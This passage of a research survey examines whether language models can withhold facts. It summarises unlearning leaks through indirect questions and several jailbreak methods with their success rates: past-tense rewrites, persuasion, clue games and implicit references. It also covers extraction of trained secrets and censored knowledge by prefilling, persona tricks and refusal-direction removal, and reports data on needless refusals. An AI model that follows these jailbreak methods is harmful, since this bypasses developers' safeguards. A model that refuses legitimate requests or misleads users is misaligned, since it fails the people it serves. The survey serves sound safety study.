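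NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' own method, adds training on related facts to NPO so that the model keeps those facts. The model refused none of the questions, but its replies shared almost no wording with the right answers. A control model never trained on the answers would sometimes guess right, so such low overlap may mean that NEDS taught the model to avoid them.

### Six kinds of reasoning

Chains are only one way to reach a fact indirectly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six kinds of reasoning with questions built from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. The alias example below uses Avery, and the others follow their examples:

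| Kind | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Join two facts through an unnamed middle item | On which continent was Louis Joseph a citizen? |
| Alias | Apply a fact to another name for the same entity | When was Old Girder born? |
| Intersection | Find what two descriptions share | What do the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? |
| Elimination | Rule out the other candidates | The minister is Fudge or Scrimgeour, but not Scrimgeour. Who is it? |
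| Rule and case | Apply a general rule to one person | What must Harry Potter do as a Quidditch Seeker? |
| Backward | Reason from a consequence that fails | All of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic, and X won't. What follows? |

The researchers compared six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights. They measured forget quality, the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

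$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

Llama answered 82.9% of the direct MQuAKE questions correctly before unlearning. If it answered 23.3% correctly afterwards, forget quality would be $1 - 23.3/82.9$, or 71.9%. A negative value means the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before.

These are the forget-quality scores for five of the methods on Llama, in percent. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Attention shifting makes the model attend less to important words in the forget set.

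| Method | Direct | Chain | Alias | Intersection | Elimination | Rule and case | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 76.7 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 63.0 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 | 52.7 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | −54.8 | −43.9 |

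Qian and colleagues do not say which dataset these scores come from, but it is probably MQuAKE, which has 500 questions of each kind. The Harry Potter set has at most 100, so a single answer would change the score by at least one point, but NPO and the task vector differ by only 0.8 points on backward questions.

The sixth method, PALU, flattens the model's leading predictions at the start of a sensitive answer. The paper's text reports a forget quality of 93.0% for Llama on MQuAKE, but its results table lists 21.0% for direct questions and at most 80.6% for any other kind. The table and comparison here leave out PALU because of this inconsistency.

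NPO fits the expected pattern, with a score of 71.9% on direct questions and lower scores on all six other kinds. Gradient ascent does not, because it suppressed chains better than direct questions. Across the three models and five methods, forget quality was lower than on direct questions in this many cases:

| Kind | Cases that leaked more than direct questions, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Alias | 10 |
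| Elimination | 10 |
| Backward | 9 |
| Rule and case | 9 |
| Chain | 7 |
| Intersection | 4 |

That makes 49 of 90 comparisons, barely more than half. Chains, which most earlier tests used, did not usually leak more.

Some of the most striking scores may not reflect leaks. Anyone can answer the backward example by logic alone, since X cannot be one of Dumbledore's students, and the wording of the elimination example also reveals its answer. If a model can answer many questions of these kinds without the removed fact, NPO's 26.8% on backward questions is not evidence that the fact survived. Testing a model never trained on the removed facts would show how many questions can be answered without them.

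After RMU, Llama kept most of its direct answers but lost more than 80% of its accuracy on alias, intersection and elimination questions. The model evidently still had the facts, so RMU seems to have disrupted how it handles those questions.

### Bringing the answers back

Qian and colleagues also tried to recover answers that the models no longer gave. They used three methods: sampling five replies and counting any correct one, storing the weights at lower precision, and repeating the key words of the question. Here are the recovery rates for Llama, which appear to come from MQuAKE:

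| Recovery method and kind of question | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | RMU | PALU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, direct | 42.4% | 49.2% | 32.6% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 78.1% |
| Sampling, multi-hop | 56.3% | 59.1% | 44.0% | 76.3% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| Lower precision, direct | 85.7% | 82.3% | 39.0% | 59.2% | 4.0% | 55.9% |
| Lower precision, multi-hop | 88.5% | 81.8% | 47.1% | 76.3% | 12.9% | 49.3% |
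| Repeated key words, direct | 51.9% | 30.9% | 12.9% | 59.2% | 0.9% | 78.9% |
| Repeated key words, multi-hop | 62.5% | 34.0% | 16.6% | 59.6% | 2.4% | 59.7% |

Across all three models, multi-hop answers had the higher recovery rate in 40 of 54 comparisons, with two ties. This pattern is more consistent than the one for forget quality, although many of the differences are small. Guessing may explain part of it, especially for sampling, because five attempts at naming a continent will often include the right one.

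The unlearning methods that best resisted recovery also reduced general ability the most. PALU cut Llama's score on a general reasoning test to 49.9% of its original level. RMU preserved 99.2% of that score, but at least one recovery method brought back 76.3% of the lost multi-hop answers. No unlearning method did well at forgetting, resisting recovery and preserving general ability together.

### When indirect questions leak more

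Most of the questions so far either name the person or test several things at once. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They had Llama 3.2 3B unlearn 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. Their indirect questions require multi-hop reasoning and replace the name with a description, such as the disaster of January 1986.

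They trained the model on direct questions only. A fact counts as known if the model reveals it in reply to any of the test wordings:

| Method | Known from direct questions | Known from direct or indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% |

PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn trains the model towards a fixed refusal. Adding questions can only raise these percentages, because one revealing reply is enough for a fact to count as revealed. With 25 facts, a rise of 12 points means three more facts. RMU's rise of 76 points means 19 more, which is far too many to dismiss on these grounds.

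Peleg and colleagues found a likely cause. RMU disrupted the model whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, even in unrelated questions, but lower-case "challenger" had no effect. This is good evidence for the name hypothesis for RMU. With JensUn, the model revealed nothing when asked indirectly, but it also lost every tested fact about the shuttle *Challenger* that was unrelated to the disaster.

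Better training data helped most methods. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions and a wider range of facts to keep, indirect questions revealed only one more fact after NPO and none after gradient difference. After RMU, the share of facts revealed still rose from 8% to 68%.

Aliases alone may be easier to cover. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) replaced people's names with aliases and found that most of the methods it tested still worked, though some of those aliases also appeared in the documents used for unlearning.

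*The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that aliases and multi-hop questions can recover supposedly forgotten information. According to the lead author's summary, *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, direct questions usually activate the main pathways that unlearning disrupts, while multi-hop questions can use other pathways that remain intact. This fits the earlier finding that an edited model retrieved an old fact from deeper layers when a question only implied the fact's subject.

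Indirect questions are therefore most likely to recover more than direct ones when a method suppresses a name or a particular answer and leaves the rest of the model working. RMU on the *Challenger* facts is the clearest example, and NPO on Phi and Llama shows a similar pattern. The pattern has exceptions. NPO on Mistral removed direct and multi-hop answers alike, and gradient ascent on Llama suppressed multi-hop answers better than direct ones.

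## Does refusal training hold when a request is reworded?

Refusal training leaves a fact in the weights, so to extract it, a reworded question only has to look like one the model should answer.

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples, but they can't include every wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that developers rely on the model to generalise from a few examples of each kind of request. If every example about a subject is an instruction in the present tense, the model could learn to refuse anyone who wants that information or to refuse only instructions of that form, since both rules fit the examples equally well.

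Several findings suggest that refusal is separate from the knowledge being withheld. Arditi and colleagues (cited in Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*) traced refusal in several open models to a single direction in the hidden states. Without that direction, the models answered. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) locates refusal mainly in the last two layers of test models that had learned to refuse a simple copying task.

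The knowledge also remains usable once a refusal fails, such as after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks lowered Claude models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Scores fell less for recalling knowledge than for reasoning.

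### Changing the tense or giving a reason

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud and malware, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each as a question about what people did in the past. They tried up to 20 rewrites per request and counted a success if a second model, acting as judge, found at least one reply harmful. These are the success rates, with GPT-4 as the judge except where the heading says otherwise:

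| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, Llama 3 70B as judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

A single past-tense rewrite worked on GPT-4o for 57% of requests, so repetition cannot explain most of the effect. Twenty attempts do, however, give the model more chances to fail and the judge more chances to make a mistake.

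Rewrites worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because those requests contain telltale words that remain when the tense changes. This suggests that the models rely partly on vocabulary when they refuse. But they don't simply memorise strings, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusals tend to carry over to other languages.

Another way to reword a request is to give a reason for it. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appealing to logic or citing an authority, and trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite requests using these techniques. In a first test, GPT-3.5 blocked all 42 plain requests but answered many of the persuasive versions. Appeals to logic and authority were among the most effective techniques, while threats had little effect.

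They then tried 50 other requests on several models. For each request, they went through all 40 techniques up to ten times, or 400 attempts, and stopped when GPT-4 gave a reply the highest harm score. This worked for 92% of requests on both Llama 2 7B and GPT-4, and for 94% on GPT-3.5. After three rounds, or 120 attempts, the rates were 68% on Llama 2 7B, 88% on GPT-4 and 86% on GPT-3.5. No requests succeeded on two Claude models of that period in three rounds.

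Persuasion can change the stated reason for a request as well as its wording. If someone truthfully claims a professional need for information, a developer may want the model to help. The high success rates therefore partly reflect the model's inability to check who is asking. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) later reported that persuasive prompts still got past safeguards and that different techniques worked best on different models.

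### Leaving the subject unstated

The past-tense questions still mentioned the dangerous subject. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Play Guessing Game with LLM*, instead gave the model clues, each fairly innocuous on its own, and left it to infer the goal. On one set of 50 requests, this method worked for 100% of requests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 98% with GPT-4 Turbo and 92% with Gemini Pro, but only 4% with Llama 2 7B and 32% with Llama 2 13B.

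Llama 2 may have resisted the clues without recognizing what they pointed to. Chang and colleagues found that it tended to refuse any prompt resembling a publicly known jailbreak, even when the question inside was harmless. The 7B model also answered only 20% of the preliminary questions about how to prevent the harm, while GPT-4 answered all of them.

The results for the other four models may overstate how well the clues work. Chang and colleagues also set the request in a fictional scene, so the clues were not the only change. They counted a reply as a success if all three annotators agreed that it contained anything potentially negative, immoral or illegal. Still, between 86% and 89% of the successful replies from these models addressed the original request.

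Wu, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *You Know What I'm Saying*, used references to earlier text. One part of a writing task introduces the subject harmlessly, and a later part refers back to it without repeating it. They tested this on the same 100 requests that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used, with Llama 3 70B as the judge:

| Model | Implicit reference, first attempt | Implicit reference, up to 20 attempts | Past tense, up to 20 attempts |
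|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 88% | 65% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 49% | 90% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 95% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 94% | 27% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the past tense far better than the other models but did no better with implicit references, so resistance to one kind of rewording is a poor predictor of resistance to another. The exact figures depend on the set-up. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had measured a 65% success rate for the past tense on GPT-4o with the same judge, 18 points lower than in this comparison.

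Wu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the same families. Larger models refused about as often as smaller ones but produced harmful content more often when they didn't refuse, probably because they are better at working out what an implicit reference means.

Both methods resemble ways of asking about a person. Clues are like a description that never names its subject. Implicit references are more like pronouns, because the subject appears earlier in the conversation, where a filter could still find it. (Splitting a request into harmless questions and combining the answers is a separate problem.)

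### Does the model miss the meaning?

Better recognition of reworded requests would not prevent every failed refusal, because a model sometimes answers a request even after identifying it as potentially harmful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found this in summaries of o1-preview's reasoning during successful jailbreaks. The model identified the possible harm in a past-tense question, then often answered anyway because the question was about history. Its answers tended to be vaguer, however, and sometimes gave general advice instead of the requested material.

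Angell and colleagues argue that unfamiliar wording only partly explains why jailbreaks work. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and found that a prompt that worked well on one model was more likely to work on another if the two models represented ordinary text similarly. They then trained some models to imitate other models' replies to harmless instructions. This made jailbreaks developed on the imitators more effective against the originals, even though the training data included none of the originals' replies to harmful requests.

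This suggests that jailbreaks exploit something in how models generally represent prompts, as well as gaps in the refusal examples. But it doesn't identify the flaw, and models with similar representations may also have similar gaps in their training. Angell and colleagues also warn that weaker judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it contains nothing harmful.

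Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, tried to separate what a request is for from how it is presented. In their simplified account, each request has a goal $G$ and a framing $F$. The goal determines a task $T$ with benefits $r_T$ and penalties $b_T$, and the framing determines how much weight $\omega(F)$ each consideration gets. The model complies if

$$\omega(F)^{\top}(r_T-b_T) > U,$$

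where $U$ is a threshold learned in training. Suppose helpfulness contributes 3 and harm contributes −5, with a threshold of 0. If both get a weight of 1, the total is −2 and the model refuses. If the framing lowers the weight on harm to 0.4, the total is 1 and the model complies, though the goal hasn't changed.

Farzam and colleagues built 6,269 prompts, many of which shared a goal or a framing with others, but not both. They used these to train a small network that splits a model's hidden state into a goal part and a framing part. A detector then compares a prompt's framing part with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompt if its framing is unusual.

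Across eight open models with up to 13 billion weights, the better version of the detector classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier method. However, the separation of framing from goal was incomplete. In Llama 3 8B, the goal explained 18% of the variation in the framing part, compared with 22% for the framing itself.

The detector would also flag harmless prompts, because Farzam and colleagues set its threshold so that about 5% of them would count as unusual. If only one prompt in 10,000 were a disguised request, the detector would flag roughly 500 harmless prompts for each disguised one. And since it detects strange framing, it would be unlikely to flag a plain question, such as when the designer of the Port Ellery footbridge was born.

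### What broader training can fix, and its cost

Developers can add reworded requests to the refusal examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the result on 50 other harmful requests. They also tested 100 borderline but harmless requests on similar subjects, to see how often the model refused needlessly:

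| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The test requests were new, so the model had learned something general about harmful requests in the past tense. This is good evidence that a developer can fix a known kind of rewording with a few hundred training examples. But the test covered only the kind of rewording used in training, so it doesn't show whether the fix would also work against clues or persuasion.

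In this experiment, eliminating past-tense successes raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to at least 22%. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the rate on everyday questions would be much lower. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more training data would probably improve the trade-off.

Refusal training seems to hold better in some newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is also less likely to refuse harmless requests. Another program wrote the jailbreak prompts, and half of them came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. Astra's resistance therefore extends at least somewhat beyond the attacks it was trained on.

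OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage because, according to the system card, OpenAI designed its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. The scores also combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show how Astra handles a change of tense or an unstated subject.

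Even at 91.5%, a persistent user could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attempts at the same request are not independent. OpenAI's tests with multi-turn attackers account for persistence by requiring the model to resist every attempt, and Astra improved on those tests too.

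In Anthropic's models, better refusal of harmful requests has sometimes come with more refusal of legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76% of the prohibited single-message requests in Anthropic's 2025 tests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Anthropic reports that the later Opus 5 scored high on such requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, however, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

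Progress hasn't been steady, either. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* notes that GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 on one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, down from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant.

Rewriting a request in the past tense is an old method that still works on some image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested it, adding more historical detail whenever a model refused, and reports success rates of 83% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% for GPT-Image-2 and 100% for the open model SD-XL. Another table in the paper gives a lower average of 62%, and 34% when requests were rewritten only once. These figures are for images, so they aren't evidence about text answers.

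*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), a small study of text requests from March to May 2026, found that stock jailbreak phrases, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, frequently led to refusals. But ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests and 40 of 55 disguised ones. The two sets asked for different things, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the disguise. Hussain also developed the prompts by trying them on ChatGPT, and some resembled ordinary technical tasks. The more basic problem is that ChatGPT often didn't refuse the plain requests.

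### From harmful subjects to named people

All four kinds of rewording were tested on harmful subjects, and withholding facts about Jordan Avery is a different task. Requests for help with fraud share features that a model can learn from many examples. But "When was the designer of the Port Ellery footbridge born?" has the same form as harmless questions about thousands of other designers. The only reason to refuse it is that the designer is Avery, so the model has to work out who the question is about and connect that person with the refusal.

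This makes broader training harder. A developer could add descriptions of Avery to the refusal examples, but would also need harmless questions about other engineers, bridges and columnists so that the model doesn't learn to refuse those too. Alternatively, the developer could train the model to refuse all questions about private people's dates of birth, which might generalise better because the rule covers a whole category. But the model would still have to recognise that the footbridge's designer is a private person, and it might refuse harmless questions about minor historical figures.

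A partial failure of refusal training also matters more when the withheld information is a simple fact. A vague answer from o1-preview to a disguised request might have given the user little practical help, but a date of birth is useful as soon as the model states it, even if only one attempt succeeds.

However, an indirect question can fail because the model cannot identify Avery from the description. This is less of a problem with harmful subjects that many texts discuss. Success rates such as 88% for past-tense requests are therefore not reliable estimates of the leak rate for private people.

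Direct evidence about people is scarce. The closest evidence comes from the RWKU experiment on celebrities, but its results for refusal training don't isolate the effect of leaving out the name.

Other tests of personal information cover different parts of the problem. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) tests whether a model gives out employees' details to the right people. It words each question three ways, but identifies the employee by name or staff number. *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (2025) scores whether models disclose or withhold personal details about public figures, but it gets past refusals by altering the model's internal activity, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot do. Seventeen of Hussain's prompts are about profiling, locating or identifying individuals, but they test whether ChatGPT will help with surveillance, not whether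 it will reveal a fact it has learned.

No one seems to have published a test of whether refusal-trained models withhold facts about private individuals identified by role or description. The rewording studies give good reason to expect leaks if the refusal examples contain only direct questions, particularly from models that are good at working out who is meant. They also suggest that including descriptions in the refusal examples would help. However, refusal training can also make a model decline questions it should answer. In the RWKU experiment, the model began to refuse questions about related people and works.

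## Can a model trained to keep a secret be questioned around it?

Researchers have trained models to keep a single secret and then tried to find it out. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, chose the secrets themselves, so they could check every guess against the truth. They built three kinds of model:

1. **A secret word.** The open model Gemma 2 9B plays a guessing game. It learned from 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints to one word ("gold", "moon" or "flag"), and from 150 more in which it refuses to say the word. One hint for "gold" is that its chemical symbol matches Australia's country code. The word itself appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
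2. **A hidden instruction.** Llama 3.3 70B receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The instruction might be to answer in the style of a telegram. The model follows it but refuses to decode it.
3. **The user's gender.** Another version of Gemma 2 9B gives advice that assumes the user is a woman, or in a second version a man. When someone asks how much iron they need, the female version recommends 18 mg a day and the male version 8 mg. If the user asks what gender they are, the model replies that it can't tell.

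A smaller model, the auditor, then read one exchange and tried to guess the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, where it was scored on how closely its best guess matched the real instruction.

"Standard" questions are ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, a description of a sunset or advice on posture at a desk. "Direct" questions try to make the model state its secret, for example by claiming that the game is over or by asking which gender box it would tick for the user. (These aren't quite the direct questions of earlier sections, because no named entity is involved.) The auditor had these success rates:

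| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a standard question | 42.1% | 23.7% | 51.8% |
| Reply to a direct question | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Direct question, with the start of the reply supplied | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Direct question, with the model writing the user's next message | 7.2% | 96.8% | 97.7% |

### Secrets that affect ordinary answers

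The first two rows show that a model can refuse almost every direct question and still reveal its secret in ordinary answers. The word model gave away its word in about 1% of replies to direct questions, but a small auditor could name the word from a single hint 42% of the time. However, the word model had learned to give hints that identify the word, which no developer would want from a model meant to withhold a fact.

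The gender model is closer to a realistic case. The auditor's 51.8% accuracy was no better than guessing between two options, but the researchers had deliberately written standard questions to which gender rarely matters. When they separately asked 400 multiple-choice questions whose right answer depends on gender, such as which range of iron intake applies to the user, the model's answers matched its assigned gender about as often as those of an ordinary model told the gender outright. Someone who knew which questions to ask could therefore have inferred the secret from the answers.

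In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained newer models to keep the same secret and asked one of them to translate a short text about a trip to the bakery into French, which marks the speaker's gender. The model used the feminine forms "je suis allée" and "contente", but when asked whether the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information. Training a model to refuse questions about gender would probably not cover translation requests, because they don't look like questions about gender.

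Across a set of such questions, all unlike those in training, their better model acted on the secret gender in 78% of cases, either in its answer or in its written reasoning. The original female model from Cywiński and colleagues was less consistent, assuming the user was male 23% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues also doubt whether the other two kinds of model represent their secrets internally. The word model might have learned to produce hints that fit "gold" without representing the word itself. This matters for detecting lies but less for preventing leaks, because a hint identifies the word either way.

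The same could happen with Jordan Avery. Suppose a company's assistant can see Avery's date of birth and has learned never to state it. If a colleague asks for a birthday card and the assistant writes "Happy 43rd", it has revealed the year. This kind of leak happens only when a task depends on the fact. The developer can prevent it by stopping the model from using the fact, but that makes the model less useful. A model that never needs to use Avery's date of birth is safer from such leaks than the gender model, whose whole purpose is to act on what it hides.

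### Starting the reply for the model

The researchers had the most success with two techniques that didn't rely on rewording questions. In the first, they wrote the opening of the model's reply, up to a phrase such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In the second, they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Both worked more than 95% of the time for the hidden instruction and the gender. People who run an open model themselves can easily use these techniques, but ordinary chatbot users usually can't.

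When Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings on the gender model, the success rate ranged from 45%, no better than guessing, to 88%. Every opening extracted the hidden instruction at least 98% of the time. But that secret was the easiest of the three to extract, because it was already in the prompt and the original Llama could decode some Base64.

The secret word was much harder to obtain, with success rates of 4.3% and 7.2%. The researchers think their training strongly suppressed one English token. When they also asked for the word in another language, the success rate rose notably. So even here, part of the protection applied to a string rather than its meaning, as the name hypothesis predicts.

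They also gave the auditor information from inside the models. On direct questions, descriptions of the gender model's active features raised the auditor's success rate from 50.5% to 87.0%. For the secret word, no such tool got above about 4%, although several reached about 85% when the model was giving a hint. A model can refuse to reveal a word without retrieving it, so the word may not be there to find at that moment. A later method, *Diff Mining* (2026), looks for tokens that a fine-tuned model favours more than the original model does. For a model whose word was "smile", it found related words such as "selfies" and "emojis".

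### Secrets that leak by accident

A model may also leak a secret in text that has nothing to do with it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven large models a secret word in the prompt, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but Claude Opus 4.6, given "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

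A second copy of the model then read two stories and picked the one written with a given word. Opus 4.6 was right 78.1% of the time and Llama 4 was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is easy because the reader is given the word and only has to match it to a story. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 guesses to name the word. It succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with Opus 4.6 but only one with GPT-5.4.

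Telling the models to avoid everything associated with the word changed how they leaked it but didn't stop the leak. The reader picked the right story only 25% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 8.8% for GPT-5.4, so always choosing the other story would usually have been right. The models avoided the word so thoroughly that its absence became a clue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret word was "lighthouse". The stronger instruction did, however, protect the exact word, which readers named in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45.

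Short jokes never leaked the secret word, mainly because models told the same stock jokes whatever the word was. Most models' five-paragraph essays didn't leak it either. A story involves many choices of setting and character, and the secret can influence each of them. A date of birth has few associations that could shape a story, so a story is less likely to reveal Avery's birthday than, say, a note in the prompt that Avery is seriously ill. The experiment tested secrets in the prompt, and facts in the weights may not affect unrelated text in the same way.

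### Censored models

All these secrets are artificial. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that companies had released. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse questions about topics like Falun Gong or the Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests they have the knowledge.

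The researchers wrote 90 test questions on 12 such topics. For the right answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini, which answers these questions accurately, and had another model check each fact. They then asked the Qwen models every question ten times, using a range of techniques:

- **Starting the reply:** they turned the question into the opening of an answer.
- **Changing the persona:** in one version, the model wrote the user's next message. In another, they dropped the chat format and gave the model a transcript in which a censored AI avoids the question, followed by the label of an "unbiased AI" whose answer the model had to write.
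- **Adding earlier conversation:** they put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real one.
- **Asking for honesty** in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.
- **Changing the model:** they removed the direction linked to refusal, pushed the hidden states towards truthfulness, or fine-tuned the model on honest answers about other subjects.

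In these results, a fact counts as revealed if more of the ten replies state it correctly than contradict it:

| Technique | Qwen3 32B: replies with a falsehood | Qwen3 32B: facts revealed | Qwen3-VL 8B: facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Starting the reply | 29.0% | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Writing as the user | 40.6% | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| Writing as an "unbiased AI" | 16.9% | 85.1% | 60.9% |
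| 16 earlier questions | 20.7% | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Asking for honesty | 35.2% | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 23.4% | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 24.8% | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty | 32.9% | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 3.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Most techniques got the models to reveal more facts. None used material about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the models' own knowledge. On the smaller model, fine-tuning for honesty nearly tripled the share of facts revealed, while asking it to be honest had almost no effect.

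Some techniques seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Putting random chat before the question made answers more truthful, and so did fine-tuning on a standard set of chat instructions. A censored model might therefore become more open during a long conversation about something else.

No technique removed every falsehood. The two best methods that need no access to the weights also worked on much larger models, with these shares of facts revealed:

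| Model | No technique | Writing as an "unbiased AI" | 16 earlier questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

Writing as an "unbiased AI" cut the share of DeepSeek-R1's replies containing a falsehood from 37.6% to 5.6%. GPT-4.1 mini's rate was 3.9%, so this is close to the lowest rate one could expect on this test.

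DeepSeek's models can also reveal withheld material in their chain of thought. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 11.1% of valid replies contained none of the topic's keywords, although those keywords had appeared in the model's reasoning.

### How the choice of questions affects the baseline

Qwen3 32B revealed 68.8% of the facts before the researchers tried any techniques, which seems high for a censored model. The main reason is how they chose the questions. They started with 960 questions, had Qwen3 32B answer each one five times, and scored a false answer 0, a refusal 50 and a correct answer 100. They then kept the 100 questions with the lowest averages and used ten of them to tune the techniques. This favoured questions that the model answers falsely over those it always refuses, and the model refused only 6.4% of the time on the final set.

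Casademunt and colleagues say they could have chosen questions the model always refuses. The baseline would then have been much lower, and they expect removing the refusal direction would have beaten every other technique. The ranking in the table therefore applies to models that mislead and may not hold for models that refuse to answer.

Models that mislead may matter more than models that refuse to answer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations of one model family, while scores for pushing an official narrative rose to the top of the scale. A tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that the censorship had ended.

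### Artificial secrets compared with censorship

When researchers train a secret into a model, they know exactly what it is hiding and can compare it with the original model. But each of these models hides one simple thing, after a single round of fine-tuning on a narrow task. Censored models withhold many connected facts that they learned in pretraining, which is closer to what a developer faces with a real person. However, nobody outside the company that trained a censored model knows what the training targeted. A false answer may reflect censorship, gaps in the model's knowledge or an official account from its training text.

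Having the model write the user's message was the best way to extract the artificial secrets, but it made Qwen3 32B reveal fewer facts than it did when no technique was used. The model tended to finish the user's message and then add a censored reply. A developer who had tested only on artificial secrets would have ranked the techniques wrongly for Qwen3 32B.

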